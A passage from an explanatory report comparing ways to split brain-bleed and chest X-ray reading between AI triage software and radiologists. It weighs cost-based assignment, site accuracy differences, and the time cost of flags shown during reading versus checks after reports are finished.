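In the first version of their paper, circulated in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues proposed using the AI's prediction to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction. If the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it would handle the case, because it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. If the prediction was uncertain, a radiologist would read the case.

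The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. In the latest version of the paper, the AI decides almost every case of airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a newer assignment method on the same data. When the scoring ignored radiologists' time, the method scored 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best single approach applied to every case.

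This is hard to apply to brain bleeds, first because AI's accuracy relative to radiologists varies. The chest X-ray AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but in Alabama "radiologists alone outperformed AI alone", according to researchers quoted by AuntMinnie. In Moscow, letting the software decide the unflagged scans would have spared radiologists about 60% of the readings, but it would have missed 45 bleeds that they caught, almost four times as many as the radiologists missed.

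It might not save much time either. A radiologist still has to check an unflagged head CT for strokes, tumors and fractures, and once the scan is open, looking for a bleed takes little extra effort. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats one condition at a time. They also warn that radiologists might change how they read if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases.

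A hospital could use the software only to check finished reports, which would keep the two readings separate without letting the software decide any scan alone. Someone would still have to weigh the two answers, but only when they disagreed.

### Flags during reading or a check afterwards?

Using the software to check finished reports better preserves an independent human reading. The radiologist has already decided whether there is a bleed, so the absence of a flag can't cause them to miss one. Radiologists who know a check will follow might still read less carefully, but they can't tell in advance which scans the software will flag.

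How long such a check takes depends mostly on the number of false flags. The table assumes three minutes per reopened scan, close to the 192 seconds per scan that the AI-REACT readers took without the program.

| Reports and software | Scans reopened per 1,000 | Time per 1,000 scans | Time per missed bleed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, Aidoc | 4 | 13 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Berlin, Aidoc | 24 | 1.2 hours | 12 minutes |
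| Geneva residents, Aidoc | 50 | 2.5 hours | 54 minutes |
| Moscow, three programs | 89 | 4.5 hours | 76 minutes |
| Toronto, in-house program | 52 | 2.6 hours | 8 hours |

A second radiologist would need 50 hours to read all 1,000 scans at the same pace, but could also find bleeds that the software had missed. The times in the table would almost triple if each check took about eight and a half minutes, the time Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite for a normal clinical reading of a scan without a bleed.

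Showing flags during the reading adds less work per flag because the scan is already open. Its effect on total reading time is unclear. AI-REACT readers took 173 seconds per scan with the program and 192 without it, but they always used it in the second session, when they knew the test system better. In the chest X-ray experiment, which varied the order, AI predictions made radiologists about 4% slower.

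An early flag can also speed up treatment. Khoruzhaya and colleagues suggest reviewing flags at the end of a shift or at set intervals, which would spare radiologists constant interruptions but delay some corrections by hours. At the health system audited in *Cross-Check QA*, staff corrected most reports within a day.

The value of an earlier flag depends on how long scans normally wait. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Bark and colleagues of 2,306 head CTs, in which the software could have alerted doctors a median of 13 minutes sooner. The alert would have come at least half an hour sooner for 17 patients, none of whom needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care.

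Hospitals could also hide the result until the radiologist has drafted a report, then show any disagreement before the radiologist signs. This would keep the first reading independent and still let the radiologist correct the report. The software is fast enough, since the three Moscow programs took between 30 seconds and six minutes per scan. But hospitals would have to stop sorting the queue by flag, as the Seoul radiologists did, because a scan's place at the top of the list would reveal the software's answer before the radiologist opened the scan.
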